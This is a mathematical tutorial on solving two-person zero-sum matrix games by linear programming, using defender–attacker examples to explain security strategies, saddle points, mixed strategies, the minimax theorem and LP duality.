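# Solving Two-Person Zero-Sum Matrix Games by Linear Programming: The Defender's and the Attacker's Programs

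## The game and the guarantee each player seeks

A two-person zero-sum matrix game models a conflict between two players, each with a finite list of actions, in which one player's loss is always the other's gain. A table of numbers describes the game completely. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice, and the number where the row and column meet is the amount that passes between them. Solving the game means finding, for each player, the way of choosing that secures the best result that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear restrictions, can solve any such game, using one program for each player.

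The defender picks one of $m$ rows and the attacker picks one of $n$ columns. If the defender plays row $i$ and the attacker plays column $j$, the defender loses $a_{ij}$, an entry of the loss matrix $A$, and the attacker gains the same amount. The defender therefore wants this number to be small and the attacker wants it to be large. In many textbooks, the row player maximises instead. Transposing such a matrix turns the maximiser's actions into columns, which matches the convention used here.

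Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* assumes that both players know the table, that both try to get the best result they can, and that they choose simultaneously. The guarantees below require less. A defender's guarantee holds whether the attacker plays well or badly, provided that the table is correct and that, if the defender randomises, the attacker cannot see the outcome of the draw before striking.

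### Three targets, one guard

A defender can protect one of three targets, and an attacker strikes one of them. If the attacker strikes an unprotected target, the defender loses 5, 3 or 1, depending on the target. The defender gains 1 from a strike on the protected target (for example, because the attacker is caught), which the table records as a loss of −1.

| | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 | Largest in row |
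|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Protect 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Protect 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Smallest in column | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

A pure strategy is a single action played with certainty. Its security level is the worst result it can produce for the player. For the defender, this is the largest entry in the row, so protecting target 1 has security level 3 and the other two actions have 5. A security strategy is one with the best possible security level, so protecting target 1 is the defender's pure security strategy. For the attacker, the security level is the smallest entry in the column, which is −1 for every target because the defender could be protecting it.

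The smallest of the row maxima, here 3, is the upper value of the game in pure strategies. The largest of the column minima, here −1, is the lower value. The lower value never exceeds the upper because, as LaValle shows in *9.3.2 Deterministic Strategies*, the entry reached when both players use their security strategies is at least the minimum of its column and at most the maximum of its row.

LaValle (2020) identifies the gap between the two numbers, 4 in this game, with the players' total regret, which is the sum of the amounts by which each could have done better against the other's actual choice. Suppose the defender protects target 1. If the attacker strikes target 2, the loss is 3. The defender could have held it to −1, so the defender has all the regret of 4. If the attacker strikes target 1, the loss is −1. The attacker could have had 3 by striking target 2, so the attacker has all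 the regret of 4. If the attacker strikes target 3, the loss is 1 and each player has a regret of 2.

### Testing for a pure saddle point

Some games have no such gap. A pure saddle point is an entry that is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column, so neither player gains by switching alone. The margins of the table above give the figures needed to test for one: the largest entry in each row and the smallest in each column. A pure saddle point exists exactly when the smallest row figure equals the largest column figure. The row and column that produce them are then security strategies, their common figure is the value of the game, and no linear program is needed. In the three-target game the two figures are 3 and −1, so there is no pure saddle point.

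Changing one number can give the game a saddle point. If protection at target 1 hardly works, so that the defender loses 4 from a strike there even when the guard is present, the first row becomes (4, 3, 1). Its maximum is 4, which is now also the minimum of the first column. The defender should always protect target 1, the attacker should always strike it, and neither has a reason to hide that choice. LaValle's *Saddle points* explains that a table can have several saddle points, but they all share one value, and it does no harm if the two players aim at different ones.

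The test reads every entry, and in the worst case no method can do much better. *An optimal deterministic algorithm for finding a strict saddlepoint* (Dallant, 2026) notes that finding a saddle point in an $n$ by $n$ table can take a number of look-ups proportional to $n^2$. For a strict saddle point, one with no ties in its row or column, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in time proportional to $n$. Building a linear program requires reading the whole table anyway, so the faster search matters mainly where each entry takes a lot of computation.

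It would be unwise to count on the test succeeding. If the entries are independent draws from one continuous distribution, an $m$ by $n$ table has a saddle point with probability

$$\frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n-1)!},$$

a formula that Cook (2020), in *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, takes from A. J. Goldman. That is 3 in 10 for a 3 by 3 table and about 1 in 9,200 for a 10 by 10 one. Cook also generated 10,000 random 4 by 3 tables, where the formula gives 0.2, and found a saddle point in a fraction 0.1997 of them. Real loss tables are not random draws, of course. In target games like the one above the chance is exactly zero: as long as every unprotected strike costs more than −1, every column has −1 as its minimum and every row has a maximum above −1.

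### What randomising buys

Without a saddle point, a player can get a better guarantee only by randomising. In *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, a 1968 RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher remarked that decision-makers resist mixed strategies because using one means leaving the decision to chance. The best answer to this objection is to calculate how much randomising improves the guarantee.

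A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The defender's is a list $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the attacker's is a similar list $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$. A pure strategy is the special case with all the probability on one action. If the players draw independently, the expected loss is

$$y'Aw = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_i\, a_{ij}\, w_j .$$

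The prime turns the column of numbers $y$ into a row so that the matrix product is defined. The product $y'A$ is a row of $n$ numbers, each the expected loss if the attacker plays the corresponding column of the table. Weighting these numbers by $w$ and adding them gives the overall expected loss.

If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between targets 1 and 2, then $y = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, and averaging the first two rows gives $y'A = (2, 1, 1)$. The defender's expected loss is then at most 2, compared with 3 for the best pure row. If the attacker also tosses a fair coin between the first two columns, then $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and the expected losses for the three rows are $(1, 2, 4)$. This guarantees the attacker an expected loss to the defender of at least 1, up from −1 for the best pure column. The interval between the two players' guarantees therefore narrows from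 [−1, 3] to [1, 2].

This works because protecting target 1 is bad against a strike on target 2, protecting target 2 is bad against a strike on target 1, and a mixture averages the bad entry in each column with a good one. The best mixture never gives a worse guarantee than a pure strategy, since pure strategies are special cases of mixtures. But a poorly chosen mixture may not help. If the defender protects each target a third of the time, the expected losses are $(3, \tfrac53, \tfrac13)$, and the security level is 3, the same as always protecting target 1. The linear programs find the best weights, with which the two players' guarantees meet at $\tfrac75$.

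A mixed strategy does not cap the loss on a particular day. Under the defender's coin toss, the loss from a strike on target 1 is either −1 or 5, never the average of 2. LaValle (2020), in *9.3.3 Randomized Strategies*, similarly notes that regret can still occur in any single trial and disappears only in the average over many. Whether the average is the right measure depends on how often the game repeats and how bad a loss of 5 is.

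### Only pure replies need checking

The security level of a mixed strategy is the worst expected loss over all the opponent's strategies, including mixed ones. Although there are infinitely many of these, the defender needs to check only $n$ of them and the attacker only $m$.

Fix the defender's strategy $y$ and write $s = y'A$ for the row of expected losses. Against an attacker who plays $w$, the expected loss is

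$$s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \dots + s_n w_n ,$$

which is a weighted average of the numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, and the attacker reaches that largest number by putting all the probability on its column. So the worst case over all mixtures equals the worst case over the pure columns. LaValle, in *9.3.3.2 Computation of randomized saddle points*, argues in this way, and Crawford (2008), in *Supplementary Handout on Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, puts the mirror image for a maximising player: a floor under the payoff against every pure action is also a floor against every mixture of them.

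For the three-target game, then, a strategy $y$ holds the expected loss to at most $v$ exactly when

$$\begin{aligned} -y_1 + 5y_2 + 5y_3 &\le v,\\ 3y_1 - y_2 + 3y_3 &\le v,\\ y_1 + y_2 - y_3 &\le v. \end{aligned}$$

There is one inequality, linear in the unknowns, for each target the attacker might strike. The security level of $y$ is the smallest $v$ that satisfies all three inequalities. For the attacker, the inequalities are reversed, with one for each row, and $v$ is a lower bound.

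In LaValle's example, each player has two actions, and the defender's loss matrix has rows (3, 0) and (−1, 1). If the defender plays the first row with probability $p$, the expected loss is $4p - 1$ against the first column and $1 - p$ against the second. Plotted against $p$, these are two straight lines, and the security level at each $p$ is the height of the higher line. The security level is lowest where the lines cross, at $p = \tfrac25$, which guarantees the defender an expected loss of at most $\tfrac35$.

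This reduction applies to the reply to a fixed strategy and does not mean that the attacker should play a pure strategy. Against the defender's coin toss, the attacker's best reply is to strike target 1 for certain, but an attacker who always strikes target 1 can count on no more than −1.

### The minimax theorem

Each player now has a best guarantee in mixed strategies. The defender's is the smallest achievable ceiling on the expected loss, the attacker's is the largest achievable floor, and the floor cannot lie above the ceiling. Whether they always meet was once an open question. The French mathematician Émile Borel suspected that some games have no single value even when both sides may mix, according to the survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, settled the matter the other way. For every finite matrix $A$ there is one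 number $V$, the value of the game, with

$$\max_{w}\,\min_{y}\; y'Aw \;=\; V \;=\; \min_{y}\,\max_{w}\; y'Aw .$$

The defender has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected loss down to $V$ against any attacker, and the attacker has one that secures $V$ against any defender. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, read the theorem as a statement about the order of play. With pure strategies it pays to know what the opponent has committed to, while with mixed strategies a player can announce the probabilities first and lose nothing by it. They also place $V$ between the two pure values,

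$$\max_j \min_i a_{ij} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min_i \max_j a_{ij},$$

and warn that for random tables these bounds are usually very loose. In the three-target game they give only $-1 \le V \le 3$.

A short modern proof of the theorem uses linear programming, which did not exist in 1928. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2023) recounts that George Dantzig explained his early ideas on the subject to von Neumann in October 1947, and von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality.

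### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here is a small one:

$$\text{maximise } x_1 + x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 + 2x_2 \le 4,\quad 3x_1 + x_2 \le 7,\quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0 .$$

A point that satisfies every restriction is feasible. The point (1, 1) is feasible and gives a total of 2, whereas (3, 0) breaks the second inequality. A program with no feasible point is infeasible, as this one would be if it also required $x_1 + x_2 \ge 4$. A program is unbounded if feasible points can push the objective past any limit. For instance, if the single restriction $x_1 - x_2 \le 4$ replaced the two ceilings, $x_2$ could grow without limit, and the total with it.

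The best point in the original program is (2, 1), with a total of 3. To be certain that nothing beats it, combine the restrictions. Multiply the first inequality by $\tfrac25$, the second by $\tfrac15$, and add. The left side becomes exactly $x_1 + x_2$ and the right side becomes $\tfrac85 + \tfrac75 = 3$, so no feasible point can exceed 3. Other multipliers give weaker bounds: 1 and 0, for example, prove only that the total is at most 4. The search for the best multipliers $u_1$ and $u_2$ is a linear program in its own right:

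$$\text{minimise } 4u_1 + 7u_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_1 + 3u_2 \ge 1,\quad 2u_1 + u_2 \ge 1,\quad u_1, u_2 \ge 0 .$$

This is the dual program. It has one variable for each inequality of the original and one inequality for each variable, and the upper bounds 4 and 7 now appear in the objective. Any feasible point of the dual gives an upper bound on the original objective at every feasible point, a result called weak duality. An unbounded program must therefore have an infeasible dual, since a feasible dual point would give a bound. For example, if the only inequality is $x_1 - x_2 \le 4$, the dual needs a multiplier $u$ that satisfies both $u \ge 1$ and $-u \ge 1$, which no number does.

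## Turning each player's problem into a standard linear program

The defender wants the mixed strategy $y$ with the lowest ceiling $v$ on the $n$ expected losses in $y'A$. Stacked in a column, the same $n$ numbers are $A'y$, where $A'$ is the loss matrix with its rows turned into columns. If $\mathbf 1$ stands for a column of ones, as long as the formula needs, the defender's problem is

$$\text{minimise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad A'y \le v\mathbf 1,\quad \mathbf 1'y = 1,\quad y \ge 0 .$$

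This is already a linear program in the $m$ probabilities and $v$, because no unknown multiplies another, and software can accept it as it stands. But it contains an equation, and $v$ may have either sign. The standard form meant here is that of the small program used above to introduce duality, which had only inequalities and non-negative variables. Dividing by $v$ produces this form. Von Stengel explains that the equation and the free variable would otherwise require a more general form of linear program, with its own version of the duality theorem.

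Suppose for now that every entry of $A$ is positive. A game from Bialas (2005), in *IE675 Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, meets this condition and is small enough to follow each step by hand. With the defender on the rows, the table is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 2 |

The smallest row maximum is 3 and the largest column minimum is 2, so there is no pure saddle point and both players need to randomise.

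### The defender's program

Each expected loss in $A'y$ is an average of positive numbers and so is positive itself. Any ceiling $v$ is therefore positive too, and dividing an inequality by a positive number keeps its direction. Dividing $A'y \le v\mathbf 1$ by $v$ gives

$$A'\,\frac{y}{v} \le \mathbf 1 .$$

The unknowns now appear only in the combination $y/v$, which we call the normalised strategy $\tilde y$. It has one nonnegative entry for each row of the table, and the right-hand side of every inequality is now the constant 1.

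The equation $\mathbf 1'y = 1$ changes as well. The entries of $y$ sum to one, so the entries of $\tilde y$ sum to $1/v$:

$$\mathbf 1'\tilde y = \frac{1}{v}.$$

In the original problem this equation restricted the strategy. After the division it places no restriction on $\tilde y$ and simply fixes $v$ as the reciprocal of the sum. Substituting that reciprocal for $v$ in the objective leaves

$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\tilde y} \quad\text{subject to}\quad A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1,\quad \tilde y \ge 0 .$$

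Many presentations skip this intermediate program, but Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, writes it out. It is not linear, because the unknowns sit in a denominator. But the reciprocal of a positive number falls exactly when the number rises, so whatever minimises the reciprocal maximises the sum. The defender's standard program is

$$\text{maximise } \mathbf 1'\tilde y \quad\text{subject to}\quad A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1,\quad \tilde y \ge 0 .$$

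For the two by two game, this means maximising $\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2$ subject to

$$\tilde y_1 + 3\tilde y_2 \le 1, \qquad 4\tilde y_1 + 2\tilde y_2 \le 1, \qquad \tilde y_1, \tilde y_2 \ge 0 .$$

A defender who tosses a fair coin has expected losses of 2 and 3 against the two columns, so the ceiling is 3. Dividing $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ by 3 gives the feasible point $(\tfrac16, \tfrac16)$, whose entries sum to $\tfrac13$. The point $(\tfrac1{10}, \tfrac3{10})$ satisfies both inequalities with equality and has a larger sum, $\tfrac25$, which corresponds to a lower ceiling of $\tfrac52$. This sum is the largest possible because adding one fifth of each inequality gives $\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2 \le \tfrac25$.

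We can think of the entries of $\tilde y$, which are not probabilities, as weights that the defender places on the rows. Each unit of weight on row $i$ adds $a_{ij}$ to a running total for column $j$, and the defender tries to place as much weight as possible without pushing any column's total above 1. If a mixture of rows adds little to every column's total per unit of weight, the defender can place a lot of it, so a large total weight means a low loss. With the fair coin, a total weight of $\tfrac13$ brings column 2's total to 1, while the best mixture allows a total weight of $\tfrac25$.

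### The attacker's program

The attacker wants the highest floor $u$ under the $m$ expected losses in $Aw$, one for each row. The attacker's problem is

$$\text{maximise } u \quad\text{subject to}\quad Aw \ge u\mathbf 1,\quad \mathbf 1'w = 1,\quad w \ge 0 .$$

Before dividing by $u$, we need to know that it is positive. The defender's ceiling must be positive because it lies above positive losses, but a floor under those losses can be zero or negative. The attacker can ignore such floors because every $w$ guarantees at least the smallest entry of the table, which is positive. Restricting the search to $u > 0$ therefore does not exclude the best floor.

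Now put $\tilde w = w/u$. The inequalities become $A\tilde w \ge \mathbf 1$, and the entries of $\tilde w$ sum to $1/u$. Making $u$ as large as possible means making $1/u$ as small as possible, so the attacker's standard program is

$$\text{minimise } \mathbf 1'\tilde w \quad\text{subject to}\quad A\tilde w \ge \mathbf 1,\quad \tilde w \ge 0 .$$

The attacker still wants to maximise the guarantee, but the program is a minimisation because its objective is now the reciprocal of the guarantee. The attacker chooses weights for the columns so that every row has a weighted total of at least 1, and keeps the sum of the weights as small as possible. If weights summing to $\tfrac25$ force a loss of at least 1 on every row, then scaling them up to sum to 1, as a probability distribution must, forces a loss of at least $\tfrac52$.

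In the two by two game the attacker minimises $\tilde w_1 + \tilde w_2$ subject to

$$\tilde w_1 + 4\tilde w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 3\tilde w_1 + 2\tilde w_2 \ge 1, \qquad \tilde w_1, \tilde w_2 \ge 0 .$$

If the attacker plays column 1 with probability $\tfrac34$, the expected losses for the two rows are $\tfrac74$ and $\tfrac{11}4$, so the floor is $\tfrac74$. Dividing the probabilities by this floor gives the normalised strategy $(\tfrac37, \tfrac17)$, whose sum is $\tfrac47$. If the attacker plays each column with probability $\tfrac12$, the expected loss is $\tfrac52$ for both rows, and the normalised strategy $(\tfrac15, \tfrac15)$ has the smaller sum $\tfrac25$.

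Each player's inequalities determine whether that player's program maximises or minimises the sum of the non-negative weights. Upper bounds require maximisation, because minimising would give the useless answer zero. Lower bounds require minimisation, because increasing the weights never violates a lower bound, so the sum has no maximum.

### There and back

Solving the normalised program answers the original question only if the change of variables has neither lost strategies nor added false ones. For the defender, take any strategy $y$ with a ceiling $v$. The steps above show that $y/v$ is feasible for the standard program and has sum $1/v$. In the other direction, take any feasible $\tilde y$ that is not all zeros and let $s$ be the sum of its entries. Then $y = \tilde y/s$ is non-negative and sums to one, so it is a mixed strategy, and dividing $A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1$ by $s$ gives

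$$A'y \le \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbf 1 ,$$

so $1/s$ is a ceiling for it. The two operations undo each other. Every strategy with a ceiling therefore matches exactly one non-zero feasible point, and lower ceilings match larger sums.

The point $\tilde y = 0$ is feasible and corresponds to no strategy, but every other feasible point has a larger sum. The attacker's program has no such exception, since $\tilde w = 0$ violates $A\tilde w \ge \mathbf 1$. By the same argument with the inequalities reversed, each pair of an attacker's strategy and a positive floor corresponds to one feasible $\tilde w$.

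The original problem also allows ceilings above a strategy's security level. The fair coin has security level 3, but 5 is also a ceiling for it, and dividing by 5 gives $(\tfrac1{10}, \tfrac1{10})$ instead of $(\tfrac16, \tfrac16)$. Both points lie on the same line from the origin, and each such line represents one strategy. Moving outward along the line lowers the ceiling until one of the inequalities becomes an equality, where the ceiling equals the strategy's security level. An optimal $\tilde y$ must be the farthest feasible point on its line, because otherwise a slightly larger multiple of it would be feasible and have a larger sum. The reciprocal of the optimal sum is therefore the strategy's exact security level, not just an upper bound.

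### Recovering the value and the strategies

At the optimum, the defender's sum is the reciprocal of the lowest ceiling, and the attacker's sum is the reciprocal of the highest floor. By the minimax theorem these two guarantees are the same number $V$, so

$$V = \frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\tilde y} = \frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\tilde w}, \qquad y = V\tilde y, \qquad w = V\tilde w .$$

In the two by two game, both optimal sums are $\tfrac25$, so $V = \tfrac52$. Multiplying the normalised strategies by $\tfrac52$ gives $y = (\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ and $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Bialas reaches the same solution by factoring the expected payoff.

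A best reply to the defender's optimal strategy need not be a security strategy for the attacker, so the shortcut Wei suggests is not safe. It holds the defender's optimal strategy fixed and chooses the attacker's strategy to maximise the expected loss against it. Against $y = (\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ both columns give an expected loss of $\tfrac52$, so every attacker's strategy is a best reply, including always playing column 1. But always playing column 1 guarantees only 1, because the defender can switch to row 1. To secure $\tfrac52$, the attacker's strategy must satisfy the attacker's inequalities, $Aw \ge V\mathbf 1$.

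### A printed form that looks nonlinear

The defender's program sometimes appears in a form that is hard to recognise. Esmalifalak, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market using Game Theory*, who model an attacker falsifying power-grid measurements, print it as

$$\text{minimise } v_1(y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1,\\
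\tilde y'\mathbf 1 = [v_1(y)]^{-1},\\
y = \tilde y\, v_1(y),\\
\tilde y \ge 0 .
\end{cases}$$

Here $v_1(y)$ is the security level of $y$. The program is not linear as written, because the second line contains the reciprocal of an unknown, the third multiplies two unknowns, and the objective is a maximum over the attacker's strategies.

The difficulty disappears once the second and third lines are no longer treated as constraints. The third line rearranges the definition $\tilde y = y/v_1(y)$. It does not restrict $\tilde y$, so it is needed only at the end, to recover $y$. The second line is the normalised form of the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. It gives $v_1(y) = 1/(\tilde y'\mathbf 1)$, and substituting this into the objective removes the last mention of $y$. The result is the intermediate program above, which minimises $1/(\mathbf 1'\tilde y)$ subject to $A'\tilde y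 \le \mathbf 1$ and $\tilde y \ge 0$. Minimising this reciprocal is equivalent to maximising $\mathbf 1'\tilde y$, which gives the standard program. Esmalifalak and colleagues do all this in one step, with the remark that the problem is "further equivalent to the maximization problem".

The two forms differ slightly. Taken literally, $v_1(y)$ is the exact security level, so the printed program admits only points at the far end of their lines. In the two by two game, it excludes $(\tfrac1{10}, \tfrac1{10})$, because the program's second line would require $v_1(y) = 5$, but the security level of the fair coin is 3. The standard program admits that point. This does not change the solution, since such points are never optimal, and linear inequalities could not describe the feasible region without them.

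Their attacker's program is the standard one, apart from a misprint that puts $\tilde x$ under the word "min" where $\tilde w$ belongs. They then solve a game with six actions on each side. The defender's normalised strategy is

$$\tilde y = (0,\ 0.049,\ 0.134,\ 0.136,\ 0.018,\ 0.183),$$

which sums to 0.520. Dividing by that sum gives the probabilities they report, about 0, 0.094, 0.26, 0.262, 0.035 and 0.35. The attacker's normalised strategy sums to 0.522. The two sums differ only because of rounding, and both give a value of 1.92 to two decimals.

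### Where the derivation comes from

Esmalifalak and colleagues cite no source for these steps. The most likely source is Başar and Olsder's *Dynamic noncooperative game theory* (1982), a textbook well known in control engineering. One clue is that the row player minimises, since Bialas remarks that authors in control theory, in particular, prefer to record losses where others record profits. Another clue is the symbol $V_m(A)$ for the value in mixed strategies. Bialas uses the same symbol in notes that draw on Başar and Olsder for the history of the minimax theorem and refer readers to their book for a proof.

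The algebra is older than the engineering textbook. Von Stengel and Wei both refer to George Dantzig's *Linear Programming and Extensions* of 1963, and von Stengel calls the division by $v$ part of the standard way to derive the minimax theorem from duality. So the notation and the four-line layout probably come from the textbook, but the method was already widely known by then.

### Converting from tables where the rows maximise

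Von Stengel and Bialas both let the row player maximise. If that player is the attacker and the entries are the attacker's gains, the payoff table is the transpose of the loss matrix, $B = A'$. The correspondence with von Stengel is then as follows.

| | Rows minimise (used here) | Rows maximise (von Stengel) |
|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | $A$ | $B = A'$ |
| Defender's strategy | $y$, on the rows | $x$, on the columns |
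| Attacker's strategy | $w$, on the columns | $y$, on the rows |
| Defender's ceiling | $A'y \le v\mathbf 1$ | $Bx \le v\mathbf 1$ |
| Attacker's floor | $Aw \ge u\mathbf 1$ | $B'y \ge u\mathbf 1$ |
| Defender's standard program | maximise $\mathbf 1'\tilde y$ subject to $A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1$ | maximise $\mathbf 1'x$ subject to $Bx \le \mathbf 1$ |
| Attacker's standard program | minimise $\mathbf 1'\tilde w$ subject to $A\tilde w \ge \mathbf 1$ | minimise $\mathbf 1'y$ subject to $B'y \ge \mathbf 1$ |

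In the two standard programs, von Stengel keeps the letters $x$ and $y$ for the normalised strategies, so the reader must multiply them by the value to get probabilities.

The letter used for a strategy doesn't reliably show which player is the minimiser. The letter $y$ belongs to the minimiser in Bialas and in Esmalifalak and colleagues, but to the maximiser in von Stengel and in Wei, even though Wei's row player minimises. *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games with Additive Utility* (2020) uses $p$ for the attacker, who plays the rows, and $q$ for the defender, who plays the columns. Verbal descriptions can also mislead. Bialas first has Player 1 winning $a_{ij}$ and later describes the same number as a payment from Player 1 to Player 2. The reader can identify the minimiser from the inequalities, as the player whose expected results must all be at most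 $v$.

If instead the defender is on the rows and the entries are the defender's own gains, the rows stay where they are and every entry changes sign, $A = -B$. A table of positive gains then becomes a table of negative losses, which the normalisation above cannot yet handle.

A two by two game without a pure saddle point cannot show whether a conversion has swapped the maximising and minimising players. Bialas notes that the optimal mixtures for the table with rows (3, −1) and (0, 1) stay the same if the players exchange aims. This holds for every such game because each player's optimal mixture makes the opponent's two actions equally good, whichever player is maximising. In larger games the swap can change the value. If the row player maximised and the column player minimised in the three-target table, the column player could hold the number to 1 by always playing the third column, and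 the row player could secure 1 by mixing the first two rows in proportions 3 to 2. The value would then be 1 instead of $\tfrac75$.

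## Why the two programs give the same value

The previous section used the minimax theorem to show that the two standard programs have equal optimal sums. Both the equality and the theorem also follow from linear programming duality, because each program is the dual of the other.

### The attacker's program is the defender's dual

The defender maximises $\mathbf 1'\tilde y$ subject to $A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1$ and $\tilde y \ge 0$. There is one inequality for each column, that is, for each action of the attacker. To find an upper bound on the defender's sum, give the inequality for column $j$ a non-negative multiplier $\tilde w_j$ and add them all up:

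$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\tilde w_j\Bigr)\tilde y_i \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde w_j .$$

The inner sum is entry $i$ of $A\tilde w$. If all these entries are at least 1, the left side is at least $\mathbf 1'\tilde y$, and so $\mathbf 1'\tilde w$ is an upper bound on the defender's sum. The search for the lowest such bound is the dual program:

$$\text{minimise } \mathbf 1'\tilde w \quad\text{subject to}\quad A\tilde w \ge \mathbf 1,\quad \tilde w \ge 0 .$$

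This is the attacker's standard program. In the game with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2), adding one fifth of each of the defender's inequalities showed that the sum could not exceed $\tfrac25$. The multipliers, $(\tfrac15, \tfrac15)$, are the attacker's optimal normalised strategy.

The original problems, before the division by $v$, are duals too. The defender minimises $v$ subject to $A'y \le v\mathbf 1$ and $\mathbf 1'y = 1$. Give the inequality for column $j$ a multiplier $w_j \ge 0$ and the equation a multiplier $u$, which may have either sign because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number. Adding everything gives

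$$v\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\bigl(u - (Aw)_i\bigr) \;\ge\; u .$$

If the $w_j$ sum to one and no entry of $Aw$ is below $u$, the left side is at most $v$ and at least $u$, so $v \ge u$. The best lower bound of this kind is the highest payoff the attacker can guarantee. Crawford builds the dual this way, one constraint at a time, and calls the multipliers shadow prices. Each player's guaranteed value is the shadow price, in the other player's program, of the equation that makes the probabilities sum to one.

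### Weak duality

Take any feasible $\tilde y$ and any feasible $\tilde w$, optimal or not. Then

$$\mathbf 1'\tilde y \;\le\; \tilde y'A\tilde w \;\le\; \mathbf 1'\tilde w .$$

The first inequality holds because every entry of $A\tilde w$ is at least 1 and the weights $\tilde y$ are non-negative. The second holds because every entry of $\tilde y'A$ is at most 1 and the weights $\tilde w$ are non-negative.

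The defender's sum is $1/v$ for some ceiling $v$, and the attacker's is $1/u$ for some floor $u$. So $1/v \le 1/u$, which means $u \le v$: the attacker can never guarantee more than the defender can guarantee to hold the loss to. The same argument with the probabilities themselves gives

$$u \;\le\; y'Aw \;\le\; v ,$$

and this version needs no positive entries. The middle term is the expected loss when the two strategies meet, which cannot be below the attacker's floor or above the defender's ceiling.

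In the two by two game, a defender who plays each row with probability $\tfrac12$ keeps the expected loss to at most 3, and an attacker who plays column 1 with probability $\tfrac34$ keeps it to at least $\tfrac74$. When both use these strategies, the expected loss is $\tfrac94$, so $\tfrac74 \le \tfrac94 \le 3$. Dividing through by the product of the two bounds gives the inequality for the normalised strategies, $\tfrac13 \le \tfrac37 \le \tfrac47$.

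### Strong duality and the minimax theorem

Weak duality alone allows the best floor to lie below the best ceiling. By the strong duality theorem, however, if a linear program and its dual both have feasible points, then both have optimal points with equal objective values.

The chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* checks that both programs are feasible when every entry in the table is positive. The point $\tilde y = 0$ is feasible for the defender. For the attacker, giving every column the same weight $N$ makes the total for row $i$ equal to $N$ times the sum of its entries. These sums are positive, so a large enough $N$ makes every row's total at least 1.

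Let $s$ be the common optimal sum. It is positive, because $\tilde w = 0$ is not feasible, so we can set $V = 1/s$ and recover the strategies $y$ and $w$ as before, with $A'y \le V\mathbf 1$ and $Aw \ge V\mathbf 1$. The defender can therefore hold the expected loss down to $V$ and the attacker can secure $V$:

$$\min_{y}\max_{w}\; y'Aw \;\le\; V \;\le\; \max_{w}\min_{y}\; y'Aw .$$

Weak duality implies that the right-hand quantity cannot exceed the left-hand one, so all three are equal. This is the minimax theorem for positive tables. The same argument works for any other table with the undivided programs, which always have feasible points because any strategy has some ceiling or floor. Von Stengel gives both versions.

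### Proving strong duality without games

The derivation would be circular if the proof of strong duality used the minimax theorem. The standard proof uses the Lemma of Farkas instead, a result about linear inequalities. In one form, the lemma states that for any matrix $M$ and column of numbers $b$, exactly one of the following is true:

- some $x \ge 0$ satisfies $Mx \le b$;
- some $z \ge 0$ satisfies $z'M \ge 0$ and $z'b < 0$.

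If the multipliers $z$ exist, the system $Mx \le b$ has no non-negative solution, because multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results would make a non-negative number less than or equal to a negative one. For example, $x \le 1$ and $-x \le -2$ add up to $0 \le -1$. The hard part of the lemma is proving that such multipliers exist for every system with no non-negative solution.

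Von Stengel derives strong duality for all linear programs from this lemma. For a game with positive entries the argument is shorter. Suppose that no feasible pair has a defender's sum as large as the attacker's. Then the system

$$A'\tilde y \le \mathbf 1, \qquad -A\tilde w \le -\mathbf 1, \qquad \mathbf 1'\tilde w - \mathbf 1'\tilde y \le 0$$

has no non-negative solution. By the lemma there are non-negative multipliers, $p$ for the first group, $q$ for the second and a single number $t$ for the last inequality, such that

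$$Ap \ge t\mathbf 1, \qquad A'q \le t\mathbf 1, \qquad \mathbf 1'p < \mathbf 1'q .$$

If $t$ is positive, then $q/t$ is feasible for the defender, $p/t$ is feasible for the attacker, and the defender's sum is larger than the attacker's, which contradicts weak duality. If $t$ is zero, then $A'q \le 0$. Since every entry of the table is positive, this forces $q = 0$, and then $\mathbf 1'p$ would have to be negative, which is impossible. So the system has a solution, and by weak duality the two sums in that solution are equal. For linear programs in general, the case $t = 0$ takes more work. One of the two programs would have to be unbounded, which is impossible because a feasible point of the other bounds it.

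The lemma has proofs that involve no games. Von Stengel presents a short one by Conforti, Di Summa and Zambelli. They take an unsolvable system of inequalities that becomes solvable if any one inequality is removed, and show that it stays unsolvable when every inequality becomes an equation. Unsolvable equations can always be combined to give $0 = -1$, and that combination supplies the multipliers. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* derives the minimax theorem directly from the lemma, without stating strong duality. The reverse derivation, from the minimax theorem to strong duality, is harder and comes later.

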